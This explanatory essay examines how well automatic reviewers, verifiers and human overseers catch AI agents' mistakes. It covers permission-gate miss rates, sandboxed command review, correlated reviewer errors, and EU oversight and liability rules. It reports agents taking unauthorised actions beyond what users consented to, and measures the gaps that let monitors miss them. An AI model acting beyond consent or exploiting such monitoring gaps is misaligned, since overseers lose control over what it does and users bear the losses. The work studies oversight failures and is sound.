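The reviewer also makes mistakes about what the user agreed to. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went too far, auto mode missed 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

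*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling an old job when several similar ones belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81 percent. Many were file edits, which it doesn't review, but it also allowed 70 percent of the unauthorised actions it did review. Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent because they wrote the requests to be hard. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since the test.

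A reviewer can also miss harm because it judges commands without seeing their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewing model then checks the changes, and Caper keeps or undoes them. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

| Review before commands run | Risky coding tasks | Tasks with harm hidden in a tool |
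|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the results may differ from those of the product Anthropic sells. The comparison between the last two rows is fair because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. Seeing a command's effects made a large difference when the command itself looked harmless.

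A browsing agent can't rehearse a hotel booking this way, because the booking happens on the hotel's computers. The closest equivalent would be a reviewer that reads the checkout page instead of judging the click that leads there.

### A safe booking for the wrong month

Browsing agents now have reviewers of this kind too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an automatic mode, the default in one version of the product, that checks each action for dangers such as leaked data or hidden instructions on a web page. The agent is not allowed to make purchases in any mode, and the guide tells users to watch it closely when money is involved. A safety check like this would probably let the Lisbon agent search for December, because typing a date is harmless.

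Catching the wrong month requires software that checks whether the work is correct. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such software for web tasks. It divides the request into separate criteria, finds the screenshots relevant to each, and checks the result against them. On two sets of runs, it passed only 1 and 8 percent of those that human annotators had marked as failures, but it rejected 32 and 31 percent of those they had marked as successes.

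Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong. At the less favourable of these rates, the verifier would pass about 57 tasks, of which fewer than two would be wrong. It would flag the other 43, and about 25 of those would be correct. The user would have fewer than half as many tasks to check, but would still have to tell the errors from the false alarms. The numbers could differ, because the runs came from one small agent.

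Some of the false alarms may have been real errors. When one group of annotators saw the verifier's reasons, they changed about 17 percent of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always because the verifier had found a failure they had missed. This is good evidence that software can detect things on a web page that people overlook.

A company also has to act on what its checker finds. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a food-ordering agent whose automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The AI judge's notes often described problems with the cart or the order confirmation. But the company had set the final check to fail a conversation only for crashes or violations of a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect on the result. The company could fix this by connecting the judge's findings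 to the final check, without using a better model.

### Preferences nobody stated

An agent or automatic check that read web pages perfectly would still need to know what the user wanted. Rosset and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable to book a restaurant through OpenTable when the user had named Resy, another booking service. They assumed that most users would not mind, but a user with a Resy voucher would.

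Users may not know their own preferences when they ask an agent to do something. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant had at least one question they could not answer without first getting an example or an explanation. People could state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation.

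Saracay and colleagues then tested shopping agents with simulated customers who formed preferences in this way. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right item 94 percent of the time when it had all the preferences from the start. When the customer had to discover them over five turns of conversation, the agent and customer together chose the right item only 28 percent of the time. The agent could search well enough, but the customers hadn't learned enough to say what they wanted or to recognise it in the final list.

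Preferences can also change during a task. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes simulated shoppers who settle for something else when their first choice is unavailable, and others who want an unusual option only once they come across it. The Lisbon traveller might see that rooms near the congress centre cost €250 that weekend and decide that a tram ride is fine after all. A reviewer that compares the booking with the original request would miss this change, and a traveller who never saw the prices would not know to reconsider.

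Checks on matters of judgement seem to be especially weak. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI reviewers' comments on instruction files for coding agents with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers found 5 to 7 percent of the concerns about things they could verify, such as outdated facts. The best AI reviewer found only 2.2 percent of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all. Many of the missed concerns were worth raising. The files' writers had acted on 71 percent of those that every AI reviewer missed and whose outcome was on record.

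### Does the reviewer miss what the agent missed?

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when both come from the same family, because they share training data and design. The chance that two checkers both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the checkers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 20 percent of errors, together they miss 4 percent when their misses are independent, 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent when they always miss the same errors.

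Evidence suggests that different models miss some, but not all, of the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 43 percent of the errors. When another company's model did one of the two reviews, they found 57 percent. But this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may simply have been a better reviewer. Song also could not verify some of the records for the first model.

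*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. When leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked agents' work, their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. The study did not establish whether the cause was similar training, unwritten conventions, or disagreement among the human raters.

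The safest check on a browsing agent is probably one that doesn't depend on another model's reading of the same page, because a second model might repeat the agent's mistake, such as treating "refundable" as meaning money back. A program can compare the date in the confirmation email with the date in the request without interpreting anything, and a map can likewise give the walking time.

### Specifying, sampling and limiting the damage

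People who delegate browsing may need different skills from people who browse themselves, such as writing a precise request, choosing which results to check, and limiting what an agent can spend. These could partly replace browsing skills, but some of the new skills depend on them.

Users need these skills most when writing a request, because people tend to rule out only the problems they have met before. The agent could reduce the need for experience by first explaining that some hotels refund in credit. But the user would then depend on the agent to recognise which words need explaining, and an agent that had misread "refundable" would not flag it.

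Sampling means checking some results to judge the rest. Suppose 5 percent of an office's 100 bookings are wrong and a manager checks ten at random. If the manager recognises every error they look at, they have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only 60 percent, the chance falls to 27 percent. Sampling saves effort, but the manager still needs to know what a wrong booking looks like. It also leaves most errors uncorrected, so it suits an office better than a traveller with one trip.

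Limiting the damage from an agent's mistake requires much less knowledge of the web. A traveller can give the agent a card with a €350 limit, insist on free cancellation, and read the confirmation email the same day. The card limit caps what a mistake can cost, even if the traveller has never heard of cleaning charges, but it doesn't help them get a better room.

### What EU law expects of overseers

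The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If long use of a system weakened that competence, an employer would have a legal reason to restore it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

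The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most consumer browsing falls outside these rules because the Act defines high risk mainly by a system's purpose, and its list of high-risk uses does not include booking a hotel or buying shoes. An agent that ranks job applicants for an employer would normally be covered, while one that helps an applicant look for vacancies probably would not. The Act also places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. It therefore does not require the Lisbon traveller to supervise the agent well, and Article 14 does not require the agent's provider to make that possible.

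### Who pays for an approved mistake?

If the traveller approves the December booking, they will probably bear the loss at first. A contract made through software generally binds the person who used it, and the hotel has supplied what was requested on the form. EU payment rules require banks to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but clicking "approve" will usually count as authorisation. It is less clear who bears the loss if the agent paid without asking or showed the traveller a different date from the one it booked.

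The traveller may have a claim against the hotel if its wording was misleading, as it might be if "refundable" meant credit and the page hid the definition. A claim against the agent's provider would depend on the provider's terms and promises, and on national law. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, are unlikely to help. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the price of an unwanted hotel room.

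Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others did more to cause. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight, with access to records and clear procedures after a failure. A provider could go further and refund losses caused by its agent's errors, even when the user had approved the action. This would give the provider a financial reason to find out which mistakes its approval screen fails to reveal.
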